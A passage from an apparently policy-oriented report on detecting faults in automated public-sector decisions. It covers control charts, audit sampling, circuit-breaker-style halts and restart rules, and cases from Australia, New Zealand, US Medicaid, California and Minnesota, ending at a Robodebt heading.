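Batch checks are poor at detecting small rises, since 86% of batches with a 4% error rate would pass. To detect these rises, the agency can add the results of the checks to a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, with limits recalculated for 200 audits a week. It must include the batches that failed, or the chart will show only those that passed.

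### Comparing the warning signals

Audits measure the error rate directly, but other signals often arrive sooner.

| Signal | When it arrives | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of decisions | Within minutes | The count is exact, but many faults leave it unchanged |
| Share of cases with an adverse outcome | Before the letters go out | The count is exact, but a rise may be legitimate |
| Staff reports | Sometimes the same day | Can identify the cause, but depends on what staff see and whether managers listen |
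| Audit results | Days after selection, if reviewers are quick | The best measure of wrongful decisions, but small samples vary a lot |
| Calls | Days after people receive letters | Also rise with volume and news coverage |
| Complaints and appeals | Weeks or months later | Can give detailed evidence, but many people never complain |

The share of adverse outcomes is useful to track because the agency knows the outcome of every case. Suppose its software checks 50,000 records a week and normally raises a debt in 10% of them. With so many records, the three-sigma formula would put the upper limit at only 10.4%. The share would probably vary more than the formula assumes because of holidays, paydays and changes in who is claiming, so there would be frequent false alarms. Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion. The agency should base its limits on how much the share has varied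 from week to week. It should also investigate sudden falls as well as rises, since a fall may mean that some data is missing.

Even a well-set limit on this share would miss the faulty data match in the running example, which leaves the share unchanged.

Calls would probably reveal that fault, but the agency should compare them with the number of notices. In 2025, weekly calls about HMRC's Child Benefit checks rose 21-fold in five weeks, while new enquiries rose to 3.6 times their earlier level. The rise in enquiries therefore explains only part of the increase in calls. The agency should also count calls separately for each exercise, since the problem did not show in HMRC's figures for Child Benefit as a whole.

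A fast but unreliable signal is a sensible trigger for a larger audit. If calls per notice double, the agency could hold the next batch and immediately audit 50 notices from it. Staff reports should prompt the same response, even when only one caseworker has noticed something odd.

### Baselines that hide a fault

A control chart can look steady even when the decisions are wrong. If the agency had started its chart after the data match broke, it would have taken 20% as its normal error rate and set the limit at 32%. The chart would have shown no problem while the fault lasted. A chart of Australia's unlawful cancellations of jobseekers' payments could also have looked steady, because the computer system used the wrong logic from the day the new law took effect.

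In manufacturing, quality means being "on target with minimum variation", according to *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons* (2001), an article in the Lancet. A control chart tests only for unusual variation, so the agency also needs an error budget to judge whether its normal error rate is acceptable. Before starting a chart, the agency should have officials check the baseline cases against the law and outside evidence. It should not keep recalculating the baseline from recent weeks, because a slowly growing fault would then count as normal. If the agency replaces the language model behind an AI agent, it needs a new baseline.

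A baseline taken from too short a period can be wrong by chance. The English government once set each hospital organisation a target for reducing infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, based on its number of cases in a single year. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe the case of Taunton and Somerset, which had 37 cases in 2002–03 but only 23 in the following year, which was used as the baseline. That unusually good year made its target much harder, and it missed the target three years running, with 40, 41 and 38 cases.

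The invented agency could make the same mistake. If it found a 2% error rate in its first ten weeks of audits, the true rate could be as high as 2.9%. At that rate, the plain chart would give a false alarm about every 37 weeks instead of every 246.

### Seasonal changes and small groups

The error rate can also rise because the agency's mix of cases has changed. Suppose 20% of its notices normally go to people with irregular work, and 6% of those notices are wrongful, compared with 1% of the rest. The overall rate is 2%. If people with irregular work receive 40% of notices every January, the overall rate rises to 3% without any new fault.

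*Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* deals with a similar problem in heart surgery, where some patients are much more likely to die than others. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, gives the formula. In a test for a doubling of the odds of an error, each case changes the running total by:

**wrongful notice: + ln(2 ÷ (1 + p))**

**correct notice: − ln(1 + p)**

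Here *p* is the expected chance of an error. A wrongful notice adds about 0.68 if the expected error rate is 1%, and 0.63 if it is 6%. A correct notice subtracts 0.01 at the 1% rate and 0.06 at the 6% rate. In January, the additional difficult cases bring more errors, but each correct notice among them also subtracts more, so the seasonal change alone should not raise the alarm. The additional wrongful notices are still harmful, and the agency should count them against its error budget.

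A serious fault that affects a small group may barely change the overall error rate. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 weekly notices go to people who work across a border, and half of those become wrongful. The overall rate rises from 2% to just under 3%, and the plain control chart would take about 34 weeks to raise the alarm. If the agency instead audited ten notices from this group each week and set the alarm at three or more errors, it would have about a 95% chance of detecting the fault in the first week. A false alarm would happen about once in 22 years.

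The agency cannot check every possible group separately, because the audits would use up its staff and the extra checks would produce more false alarms. It could start with groups whose records pass through a different data source or rule, since a fault there may affect only them.

### Alarms that nobody has to answer

Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that two monitoring systems began raising alerts in mid-2007 about several types of patient at Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital organisation. The hospital repeatedly blamed the way it coded its records. The regulator began investigating only in March 2008, and eventually found sustained excess deaths, particularly among emergency patients, and many organisational failures.

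Coding problems do cause false alarms, so the hospital's explanation was plausible. But someone could have tested it by comparing a random sample of patients' notes with the codes. When an agency has an innocent explanation for a rise in wrongful notices, someone outside the team that sends them should test it in the same way. The agency should also decide in advance who must respond to an alarm, how quickly, and what happens to the next batch in the meantime. While the faulty data match is running, the agency sends another $1.2 million in wrongful demands for each week it spends arguing about whether the alarm is real.

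## Building an automatic halt and deciding who restarts it

An automatic halt stops the notices as soon as an alarm goes off, so nothing goes out while the agency argues about whether the alarm is real. Managers who think the alarm is false must then show that it is safe to start again, whereas without a halt, staff who suspect a fault would have to persuade managers to stop sending notices.

### What to settle before the first alarm

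The invented agency has six choices to make.

| Choice | Possible setting for debt notices |
|---|---|
| Signal | Wrongful notices found in random audits, or a written legal doubt about the rules |
| Threshold | 6 wrongful notices among the last 60 audited |
| Scope | Every notice that relies on the same data match |
| Work in progress | Hold unsent notices and pause the notice period on letters already sent |
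| People to tell | Call-centre staff and the ombudsman the same day, then everyone with a pending notice |
| Restart | An official outside the debt team decides, after staff have looked for the cause and checked a trial batch |

A halt on one rule or one region delays fewer correct notices, but it works only if the agency knows where the fault is, and on the first day it usually doesn't. It is safer to stop every notice that might share the fault, then release them in groups as staff clear them. Using many small halts instead of one also produces more false alarms. The threshold in the table would stop correctly working software about once every four years. If the agency ran a separate halt with the same threshold in each of ten regions, it would expect a false halt about every five months, and it would need ten times as many audits.

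An agency that halts new notices can easily forget the letters it has already sent. With four weeks' notice, up to four weekly batches are waiting to take effect when the halt begins. Each contains about 400 wrongful debts, so unless the agency stopped those batches too, up to about 1,600 wrongful debts worth $1.92 million would take effect over the next month.

Like a volume cap, the halt should act on the service that posts the letters, so that it still works if the decision software malfunctions as Knight Capital's trading software did.

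### The three states of a software circuit breaker

Programmers have a standard design for stopping and restarting automatically. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, describes the problem it addresses when one program depends on another across a network. If the second program stops responding, requests pile up and can make the first fail too. A circuit breaker sits between the two and has three states, with names taken from electrical wiring, where current flows only through a closed circuit.

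| State | In software | For debt notices |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Requests go through while the breaker counts failures | Notices go out while auditors count wrongful ones |
| Open | Requests fail at once, without reaching the other program | The agency holds every notice |
| Half-open | After a set time, a trial request goes through: success closes the breaker, failure opens it again | The software prepares 100 notices, and officials check them all before any goes out |

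An agency would have to change how the breaker counts failures. The article's sample code opens the breaker after five failures, but any success resets the count to zero. That works when the other program has stopped answering altogether. But at a 20% error rate, auditors would have to check about 3,900 notices on average before finding five wrongful ones in a row, which would take nearly 20 weeks at 200 a week. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* instead counts failures within a set interval, which is closer to what an agency needs.

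However, Microsoft's rule for closing the breaker is too strict for debt notices, because it requires a run of successes and a single failure opens the breaker again. Even at the agency's ordinary 2% error rate, 100 trial notices would all be correct only about 13% of the time. If the agency allowed up to four wrongful notices in the trial, software with the ordinary error rate would pass 95% of the time. Software with a 10% error rate would pass about 2% of the time, and software with a 20% error rate would almost never pass.

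A software breaker can test itself because a failed trial request does little harm and the result arrives at once. A wrongful debt notice harms someone, and the error may go unnoticed for weeks. The agency should therefore run its trial on unsent notices and leave the restart to a person. Checking 100 notices would take its reviewers about half a week.

The *Circuit Breaker* article recommends logging every change of state and letting operations staff open or close the breaker by hand. An agency should let any caseworker with a credible reason stop the notices, at least for a day, but allow very few people to restart them.

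### Trading halts in the United States

US stock exchanges adopted market-wide halts in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell by more than 20% in a day the previous October. Now, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The first two halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m.

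The halts had stopped trading only once, in October 1997, before the pandemic triggered the 7% halt four times in March 2020. The fullest account is the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges and FINRA, which oversees US stockbroking firms, with advice from large financial firms. On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the market opened. Each halt stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities.

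On all four days, the exchanges opened a shared conference call before the index reached the threshold and stayed on it until every security was trading again. They also sent notices that gave the reopening time to the second and explained what would happen to waiting orders. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts began. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange had no automatic link, so it stopped trading by hand when it heard the announcement on the call. That took about a minute, and traders exchanged about 4,400 futures contracts in that time. The exchanges rehearse the procedure several times a year, and the MWCB Working Group wanted more trading firms to be required to take part.

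Narrower halts, known as Limit Up/Limit Down, cover individual shares. Regulators introduced them after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. A share cannot trade outside a band around its recent average price, and trading in it pauses for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band. When the whole market reopened in March 2020, these halts stopped trading in many individual shares, more often for rising too fast than for falling.

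The Working Group concluded that the market-wide halts had calmed the market, because volatility fell soon after each reopening. Its members run the halts, so they had an interest in that conclusion. An independent comparison, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* (Li and Yao, 2023), found that volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, but that the halts encouraged people to buy the hardest-hit shares and helped to stabilise the market overall. On three of the four days, the index still closed below the level that had triggered the halt.

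### Whether a threshold causes a rush

A trading halt might cause the selling it is meant to stop. Investors who fear a halt will keep them from selling may sell before it begins, which pushes the price closer to the threshold that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a mathematical model of a market with and without a halt. In the model, shares become riskier to hold as the threshold for a halt approaches, because their owners could not react to news while trading was stopped. The price has to fall further to attract buyers, which makes a halt more likely. Trading in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020 fitted the model. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that trading increased as the market neared a threshold, and that volatility rose at an accelerating rate.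 The data are weaker evidence than the model, because bad news both pushes prices towards the threshold and makes investors nervous.

Other research found the opposite. WFE, the stock exchanges' trade body, reports that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the March 2020 halts. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) found that trading slowed as prices approached the limit, whether or not traders knew where the limit was. Moise (2023), in slides on the single-share limits, describes conflicting results from earlier studies, most of which used older data or data from other countries.

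China's halt clearly went wrong. It came into force in January 2016 and stopped trading for 15 minutes if share prices fell 5%, then for the rest of the day if they fell 7%. Prices reached those limits on 4 and 7 January, two of the first four trading days, and the authorities dropped the scheme that week. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the magnet-effect model, told Vereckey that a country whose share prices normally move a lot needs a wider threshold than the United States.

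Staff can rush to send notices before an automatic halt. If reviewers have found five wrongful debt notices and a sixth will trigger the halt, a team with a deadline might send next week's batch early. Reviewers might also hesitate to record the sixth. A volume cap prevents the rush, and the agency can reduce the reviewers' hesitation by hiding the running count from them.

### How agencies differ from markets

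The S&P 500 has a new public value every second, and nobody has to investigate whether it is correct. An agency, however, has to estimate its error rate from a sample of decisions, and even fast reviewers finish days after those decisions are made.

Waiting is also less useful to an agency than to a stock market. A 15-minute pause gives investors time to gather information before an auction sets a new price. A pause does not fix a faulty data match, so the agency should not restart its system automatically after a set time.

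A trading halt treats buyers and sellers alike, but halting an agency's decisions can help some people and harm others. Halting debt notices helps people who owe nothing but delays money owed to the public. Halting benefit payments would harm people who had done nothing wrong. An agency therefore cannot simply stop everything the way an exchange does.

Agencies can still prepare in advance, as the exchanges did. The exchanges had decided what threshold would trigger a halt, how long it would last and how to treat waiting orders years before March 2020, so nobody had to negotiate these rules during a panic.

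### Australia's pause

In Australia, officials had to decide for themselves whether to stop the system that was cancelling jobseekers' payments under outdated rules. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, jobseekers who keep missing appointments or other required tasks can have their payments cancelled, in which case they lose at least four weeks' income and must apply again.

The system made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness.

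Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, while advising the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. Its secretary, the department's most senior official, paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the first warning. By continuing them until then, DEWR had passed the risk to jobseekers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September, but found that the draft advice gave the department enough reason to act well before July.

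If the cancellations came at an even pace, about 350 of them followed the lawyers' warning, and more than 100 of those followed the draft advice. DEWR later repaid 604 people an average of about A$1,445 each. At that rate, pausing 36 cancellations a month would have cost the government only roughly A$52,000 a month, plus any effect on other jobseekers' behaviour.

A halt based on audits would not have helped, because the quality checks at both agencies were based on the assumption that the automatic cancellations were lawful. The table for the invented agency therefore includes a written legal doubt as a signal. The agency could stop the affected decisions five working days after receiving one, unless a senior official signed and published reasons for carrying on.

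DEWR ordered the pause without telling the public. A note in a statistical release mentioned it in late November 2024, and the secretary announced it in February 2025. That month, seven months into the pause, Services Australia, which makes the payments, wrote to tell a jobseeker that their payment might be cancelled the next time they missed a requirement. DEWR did not revise its guidelines for employment service providers until June 2025.

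The pause was also too narrow at first. After the secretary's decision, the system wrongly cancelled another 45 people's payments under a separate provision. DEWR stopped cancellations under that provision in September 2024, then paused further penalties in March and July 2025. It also began checking more closely that staff and systems were following the pauses, according to DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program*.

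Most payment suspensions continued. The Antipoverty Centre, a campaign group, cites official figures showing that providers issued 618,000 suspension notices between July and September 2025, up from 504,000 in the previous quarter. The figures do not show that suspensions replaced cancellations. People get the money back if they meet the requirement in time, but the pause did little to help someone who needed the money for rent that week.

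DEWR has been more careful about restarting. In August 2026 its new secretary, Duggan, announced in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that two kinds of decision would resume in just under 12 weeks if they passed testing. On 26 October DEWR resumed suspending payments to people who refuse a job and cancelling payments to people who do not get back in touch within four weeks. Before resuming these cancellations, it corrected a dating error that had cut about two days from the four weeks since December 2020. Cancellations for refusing a job or repeatedly missing requirements remain paused. DEWR expects to resume them in early 2027, with officials considering each person's circumstances.

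Duggan's statement set no error rate at which DEWR would stop again. It also left the decision to restart to the secretary, who is responsible for the system. The Ombudsman had recommended nothing stricter, but someone outside the department would have been better placed to refuse a restart.

### How halts fail

False alarms are the least harmful failure if the agency can clear them quickly. Software that works correctly would usually pass the 100-notice trial, so a false halt could end within a few days. Frequent false alarms are more dangerous because managers may respond by raising the threshold.

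US regulators once raised the threshold for the first market-wide trading halt to a 10% fall in the Dow. The index fell 9.2% in the flash crash, so trading continued. IEX (2020), a US stock exchange, writes that the consensus afterwards was that a halt would have been better. Regulators then lowered the threshold.

A small change can matter just as much to an agency. Suppose managers raised the threshold for a halt from six wrongful notices in a sample of 60 to ten. If the error rate were 20%, the chance that one sample would stop the notices would fall from 99% to 79%. At an error rate of 10%, it would fall from 56% to 7%. Nobody should be able to raise the threshold during a halt, and the agency should publish any increase made at other times, with the reason for it.

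Managers may also restart the system before anyone knows what went wrong. A trial batch can miss an intermittent fault. If the faulty records arrived only in the first week of each month, a batch run in the third week would pass. Staff should therefore rerun the notices that set off the alarm and confirm that the repaired software gets them right.

They should also rerun cases that the old software handled correctly, because a repair can cause new errors. In 2023 DEWR fixed two faults that had kept people in the penalty stage for too long, but the repairs created a third, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. DEWR found another fault less than three months after the July 2024 pause, and in 2025 an outside review by Deloitte concluded that the system was too unstable for anyone to vouch for its decisions. If DEWR had restarted the system quickly after correcting only the first legal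 error, it would have exposed people to the other faults.

Sometimes staff will search thoroughly and find no cause. The agency cannot hold debt notices forever, so it could restart at 1,000 notices a week and use all 200 of its weekly reviews on them. If the fault returned, about 200 wrongful notices would go out each week instead of 1,000, and the automatic halt could still stop them.

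## Choosing what a halt stops: payments or adverse actions

An agency that suspects a fault can halt adverse actions, such as debt collection and benefit suspensions, or it can halt payments. Both halts can use the same triggers and restart rules, but they differ in who bears the loss. Halting adverse actions lets some improper payments continue, while halting payments leaves eligible people without income until the agency has finished checking.

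### What each halt costs

Suppose the invented agency can halt one of three streams for a month, either debts, benefit terminations or payments, and each stream has 5,000 cases. Debts average $1,200 and benefits are worth $800 a month. A fault has made 20% of the debts and 20% of the terminations wrongful, while 5% of the payments are improper. For simplicity, a dollar that an eligible person goes without counts the same as a dollar paid to someone ineligible.

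| What the agency halts | Cost of the halt | What the halt saves |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 debt notices | $18,000 in interest on the correct debts | $1.2 million in wrongful demands |
| 5,000 terminations | $3.2 million paid to 4,000 ineligible people | $800,000 for each month that 1,000 eligible people would have waited for a correction |
| 5,000 payments | $3.8 million withheld from 4,750 eligible people | $200,000 in improper payments |

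Halting debt notices does little harm, while halting payments does a great deal. The case for halting benefit terminations is less clear, because the halt breaks even only if the people wrongly cut off would otherwise have waited four months to get their benefits back.

The case for a halt is much stronger when the software ends benefits because of missing paperwork. CMS, the US Medicaid agency, assumes that half of the terminations made for this reason are wrongful. If that were true of the 5,000 terminations here, the halt would cost $2 million and save $2 million for each month of waiting, so it would break even after one month.

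Counting all dollars equally is a value judgement, and it understates the harm to someone who misses a rent payment. If the agency gave an eligible person's dollar double weight, the halt on terminations in the table would break even after two months instead of four. The agency should choose that weight before a fault appears, and publish it.

### When organised fraud reverses the answer

Many improper payments go to real claimants whose circumstances have changed. The agency knows who they are and can recover some of the money from later benefits. But a fraud ring that uses stolen identities disappears with the money, and if this month's false claims succeed, it can submit more next month.

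With equal weights, holding payments is worthwhile once more than half of the money held is improper. The next table adds a fraud ring that submits 600 of the 5,000 claims, in addition to the usual 250 improper ones.

| Payments held for a month | Improper payments stopped | Income withheld from eligible people |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000, without the ring | $200,000 | $3.8 million |
| All 5,000, with the ring | $680,000 | $3.32 million |
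| 700 that share bank details with known false claims, of which 560 are the ring's | $448,000 | $112,000 |

Even with the ring, holding every payment does far more harm than good. Holding only the 700 linked claims stops 93% of the ring's money and affects 140 eligible people instead of 4,150.

Sometimes the agency has no such link but knows that the ring is submitting new claims. If 1,000 of the 5,000 claims are new and the ring submitted 600 of those, holding all the new claims for a month stops $480,000 in fraud and withholds $320,000 from eligible people. That reverses the usual answer, and the 4,000 existing recipients still get their money. But the other 400 applicants may have just lost their jobs, and a month's hold will probably cause some of them to miss rent. A three-day hold may not, so the agency should aim to check identities within days.

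### New Zealand's suspensions

In 2026 New Zealand introduced a process that stopped payments by default. From 2 March, the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) had to review certain benefits at least once every 52 weeks. MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) puts the number of people reviewed at about 330,000 a year. Each receives a form asking whether their circumstances have changed. Software processes online forms that report no change, and staff process the rest. Work and Income's guidance for claimants, *Confirming your circumstances*, warns that payments "will automatically stop on the due date" if they have not returned the form. Most people who still do not respond lose the benefit altogether eight weeks later.

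Before Parliament passed the law, MSD reported in its required disclosure statement on the *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Bill* (2025) that nobody had tested whether the provisions were workable, apart from some high-level analysis and modelling. MSD also recorded that the Privacy Commissioner expected human oversight wherever there was a risk of inaccurate decisions, to help prevent large-scale errors.

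MSD had forecast that about a third of the people who replied would report a change, but about 80% did, and staff had to assess their forms. Fewer people than expected replied online, and a fault stopped the emails telling people they had a letter waiting. Forms piled up, and some people lost payments even though they had replied.

The forecast implied that staff would assess 110,000 forms a year if everyone replied. At the actual reply rate of 80%, the volume cap formula gives 110,000 ÷ 0.80 = 137,500 reviews for that many forms. MSD had already carried out about 137,000 reviews by early September, so it had gone through roughly a year's planned staff work in six months. It could not simply slow down, because the law set the 52-week deadline.

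| Who lost payments | People | Arrears | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on main benefits | 2,460 | NZ$390 on average | MSD had not processed their forms |
| People on supplements, such as help with housing costs | 11,990 | NZ$140 on average | MSD had not processed their forms |
| Pensioners and veterans who receive a winter energy payment | 16,270 | At most NZ$301 for a single person | The law failed to protect the payment |

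The first two groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Some suspensions ended before the next payday and cost nobody any money. MSD's reporting systems could not show whom the backlog had affected, so staff went through about 51,000 files one by one. MSD has paid the arrears, but the law does not allow it to pay compensation, according to Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS* (2026).

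The winter energy payments stopped for a different reason. MSD had intended pensioners and veterans to keep receiving them even if they missed a review, but nobody wrote that into the law. The software followed the law, so an audit comparing its decisions with the law would have found no errors.

The season's payments began on 28 April, and on 30 April a staff member asked why some clients had lost theirs. Waatea News reports that staff, clients and MPs' offices asked more questions over the next three months, and that MSD kept replying that the system was working as the legislation intended. The opposition Labour Party also emailed the ministry about the problem in June, according to *What's going on at the MSD?* (Oliver, 2026). Senior leaders learned the full extent of the problem on 13 August, 15 weeks after the first query.

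MSD could have paused these suspensions on 30 April while somebody checked what the policy was meant to do. Officials could not have been sure of the answer that day, but they risked at most a few hundred dollars per household. In the end, a pause would have cost nothing, because MSD had to pay all the money anyway.

### No suspension while a reply is waiting

The backlog would have done much less harm if a reply had paused the process until an official dealt with it, as suggested earlier for debt notices. On the due date, the software would look for the date the agency received the form and could suspend only people whose form had not arrived.

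New Zealand's law can be read as already requiring something like this. Under the *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Act 2025*, MSD must suspend payments if the person "fails to comply" with a request for information, and someone who sent everything in on time has complied. But an MSD manager quoted by Oliver said that some responses "were not fully processed before their expiry date", so the software seems to have checked whether staff had finished with a form instead of whether it had arrived. The Act also excuses MSD from a review when a fault disrupts its automated system, but it has no such exception for a shortage of staff.

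The rule would have protected the people in the first two rows of the table, provided that MSD recorded each form on arrival. Only about 46% of reviews came back digitally. The mailroom has to log paper forms before anyone assesses them, because the computer system has no record of a form in an unopened envelope. Until the mailroom has caught up, the agency should not suspend anyone whose form might be waiting to be logged.

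The rule would not have protected the winter energy payments, because those pensioners and veterans had not completed the review in time. They needed a second rule to prevent a missing form from stopping a payment that does not depend on the form's answers.

Paying people while their replies wait does let some improper payments through. Suppose the agency is a month late processing 1,000 replies, each from someone who receives $800 a month, and 10% of these people no longer qualify. The rule leads to $80,000 in overpayments to 100 people, but it keeps 900 eligible people from going without $720,000. The agency has a good chance of recovering the $80,000, since many of those 100 people will have reported the change themselves.

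Some people might send in a blank form to gain time. The agency can guard against that by checking for missing answers when a form arrives and giving the person a short deadline to complete it.

The rule also makes the agency bear the cost of its own delays. When a backlog stops people's benefits, the agency saves money for as long as the backlog lasts. If payments continue, each week of delay costs the agency money. Unlike claimants, the agency can shorten the delay by hiring staff or sending fewer forms.

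The later *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* uses a better test for one kind of review. A sick or disabled person would have to make sure that MSD "has received" new medical evidence by a set date, but staff would not need to have read it by then. The bill would also extend the annual reviews to more benefits and let MSD automate more decisions, so a poor workload forecast could affect more people next time. MSD's own review recommends that someone independent challenge its forecasts before major changes.

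### The Medicaid pause of 2023

In the United States, Congress gave the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) the power to order states to halt some Medicaid terminations. States had to keep people enrolled during the pandemic, and in 2023 they began checking eligibility again. AONL's *CMS releases rule implementing new Medicaid renewal enforcement authorities* (2023) explains that a law passed for that period let CMS fine a state and require it to submit a plan to correct its failures and to suspend procedural terminations. In a procedural termination, the state ends coverage because the person did not complete the process, such as by failing to return a form, without having found them ineligible.

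States first try to renew people's Medicaid coverage automatically, using information they already hold. In August 2023 CMS found that several states' systems were checking eligibility by household instead of by person. Children can qualify at higher incomes than their parents, so a family might include a parent who needed to send more documents and a child who plainly still qualified. In such cases the software renewed nobody in the household automatically, according to Georgetown CCF's *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023). If nobody then returned the paperwork, the child lost coverage too.

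CMS told every state on 30 August to check for the fault. By 21 September, 29 states and Washington, D.C., had reported it, and nearly 500,000 people were due to get their coverage back, according to CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023). Healthcare Finance News reported that at least 7.1 million people had lost Medicaid by then, for all reasons.

States had to pause procedural terminations only for people the fault could affect, and could avoid the pause if they ensured that nobody eligible would lose coverage. They kept removing people they had found ineligible. The cost comparison favours this kind of narrow halt because a large share of the terminations it stops are likely to be wrongful.

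States paused to avoid further action by CMS, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2023), so CMS did not have to impose the halt. HFMA's *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries* (2023) reports that a state that refused might immediately have lost the extra federal pandemic funding it was still receiving. Such a threat works quickly when the regulator has found one specific fault and can tell states exactly what to stop.

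CMS probably cannot use the same power over the Medicaid work requirements due by January 2027, because Congress tied it to failures between April 2023 and June 2024. Definitions written for it remain in the federal rules, but the eCFR text refers to the ordinary requirements for renewing eligibility and does not mention work. CMS could still threaten to withhold federal funding under its general powers, though that would be clumsier than ordering a state to stop one kind of termination. If a state's software misread people's work hours in 2027, a clear power to order a pause would be more useful than it was in 2023, because states have little experience checking work hours. Congress could restore the power before the first large wave of terminations.

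### Payment freezes in California and Minnesota

Halting payments was easier to justify in California, where organised groups had used stolen identities to claim billions of dollars in unemployment benefits during the pandemic. Around the start of 2021, the state froze about 1.1 million claims that a contractor's software had marked as suspicious, and required claimants to prove their identity before it resumed payments. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises lawmakers, later reported that about 600,000 of the claims were legitimate.

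At most 45% of the frozen claims were therefore fraudulent, just below the break-even point of 50%. The true figure may be lower, because some eligible people probably never managed to prove their identity. The freeze could still have been worthwhile if the false claims were for larger sums, or if the freeze deterred new ones. But it stopped the income of the 600,000 people with legitimate claims during a pandemic. Releasing the claims with the weakest evidence of fraud first would have reduced this harm relative to the fraud prevented.

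Minnesota planned a narrow hold on payments but ended up with a broad one. In October 2025 its governor ordered checks on claims for 14 Medicaid services at high risk of fraud, including personal care, medical transport and day centres for adults. Providers submit these claims, so a hold affects patients only indirectly. *Program Integrity* (2025), a presentation by the state's Department of Human Services (DHS), describes the plan. Every two weeks, a contractor called Optum would analyse the claims and flag any that looked suspicious, and DHS officials would decide whether to pay them. DHS aimed to pay most claims within 30 days and expected some to take up to 90.

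On 30 December DHS held every payment for all 14 services, according to Minnesota Reformer's *DHS abruptly delayed all payments to providers of 14 Medicaid services* (2026). Providers had understood that it would delay only suspicious claims. Payments resumed about two weeks later, but a providers' association said that roughly 40% of December's claims were still unpaid and might not be paid for another two weeks. One home-care agency was missing more than $200,000. At another, some carers stopped coming to work because the agency could not promise to pay them, and its owner tried to look after clients in their place. Some of the agency's 45 clients could not get out of bed or take their medicines without help.

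In the first round of checks, DHS rejected about 20 claims. That is very few for a hold that stopped everyone's payments, though it does not prove that there was little fraud. A former federal prosecutor who had worked on the state's fraud cases suspected that at least $9 billion paid for these services since 2018 was fraudulent. The new checks may have missed well-disguised claims, or dishonest providers may have stopped billing once they knew about the checks. Either explanation is also a reason to doubt that a blanket hold would catch much.

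A state in this position could pay established providers an advance based on their usual monthly claims and hold only the excess. If a provider that normally claims $200,000 claimed $500,000, the state would pay $200,000 at once and examine the other $300,000. Honest providers could still pay their carers, and a fraud ring could not quickly increase what it took. A long-running fraud would still receive its usual amount, so the state would need investigators for those cases.

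Five months later, Minnesota cut off providers because of its own backlog. CMS had threatened to withhold $2 billion a year unless the state took action against fraud, and the state promised to recheck about 5,500 organisations by the end of May 2026. It had less than five months to review documents and visit thousands of sites, which would normally take years. On 31 May it removed about two-thirds of the organisations from the programmes, according to Disability Scoop's *Care Left In Limbo Amid Medicaid Fraud Crackdown* (2026). One was Pine River Group Home, which had submitted its paperwork in February, but staff had neither processed it nor visited the home.

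After an outcry, the state let organisations continue billing if they appealed. More than 2,730 did, and by late July it had approved about 750, including Pine River. One company owner whose appeal was still pending said the state had not paid her for months and she had sold her wedding ring to pay her staff. DHS had no clear count of how many people relied on the providers it had removed. A rule against acting against a provider while its paperwork is pending would have protected Pine River. The state could also have sent its inspectors first to the providers that had not replied or whose bills looked suspicious.

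CMS still paused a total of $549.7 million in federal Medicaid funding for Minnesota between February and July 2026, and the state has contested $519.2 million of it, according to KFF's *Pauses in Federal Medicaid Funding for Minnesota* (2026). The threat of losing federal money had led Minnesota to remove providers before checking them, whereas a similar threat in 2023 had led states to stop removing people until they could check each person properly.

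## Keeping savings targets from overriding the limits

A savings target can put an agency under constant pressure, much as the threat of losing federal money did in Minnesota. In effect, the target adds a minimum number of adverse actions to the maximum set by a volume cap.

Suppose the finance ministry expects the invented agency to raise $300 million a year in debts. At $1,200 each, that takes 250,000 notices. The agency normally sends 5,000 a week, so it would need 50 weeks to meet the target and could stop for only two. A cap of 1,000 notices a week would limit it to $62.4 million a year, so it could not meet the target without breaking the cap.

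Even an honest manager who answers for a savings target has a reason to put off a halt and dispute a failed audit. Wrongful notices count towards the target unless somebody subtracts them, so if the agency keeps demanding $6 million a week while its data match is faulty, its savings look normal. If it halts, it records no savings. After a ten-week halt, it would have to send about 5,950 notices a week to catch up, so it would be sending them fastest just after repairing its software. A failed audit would also reduce the recorded savings, since cancelling the 15,000 wrongful debts in the running example would remove $18 million.

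### Robodebt

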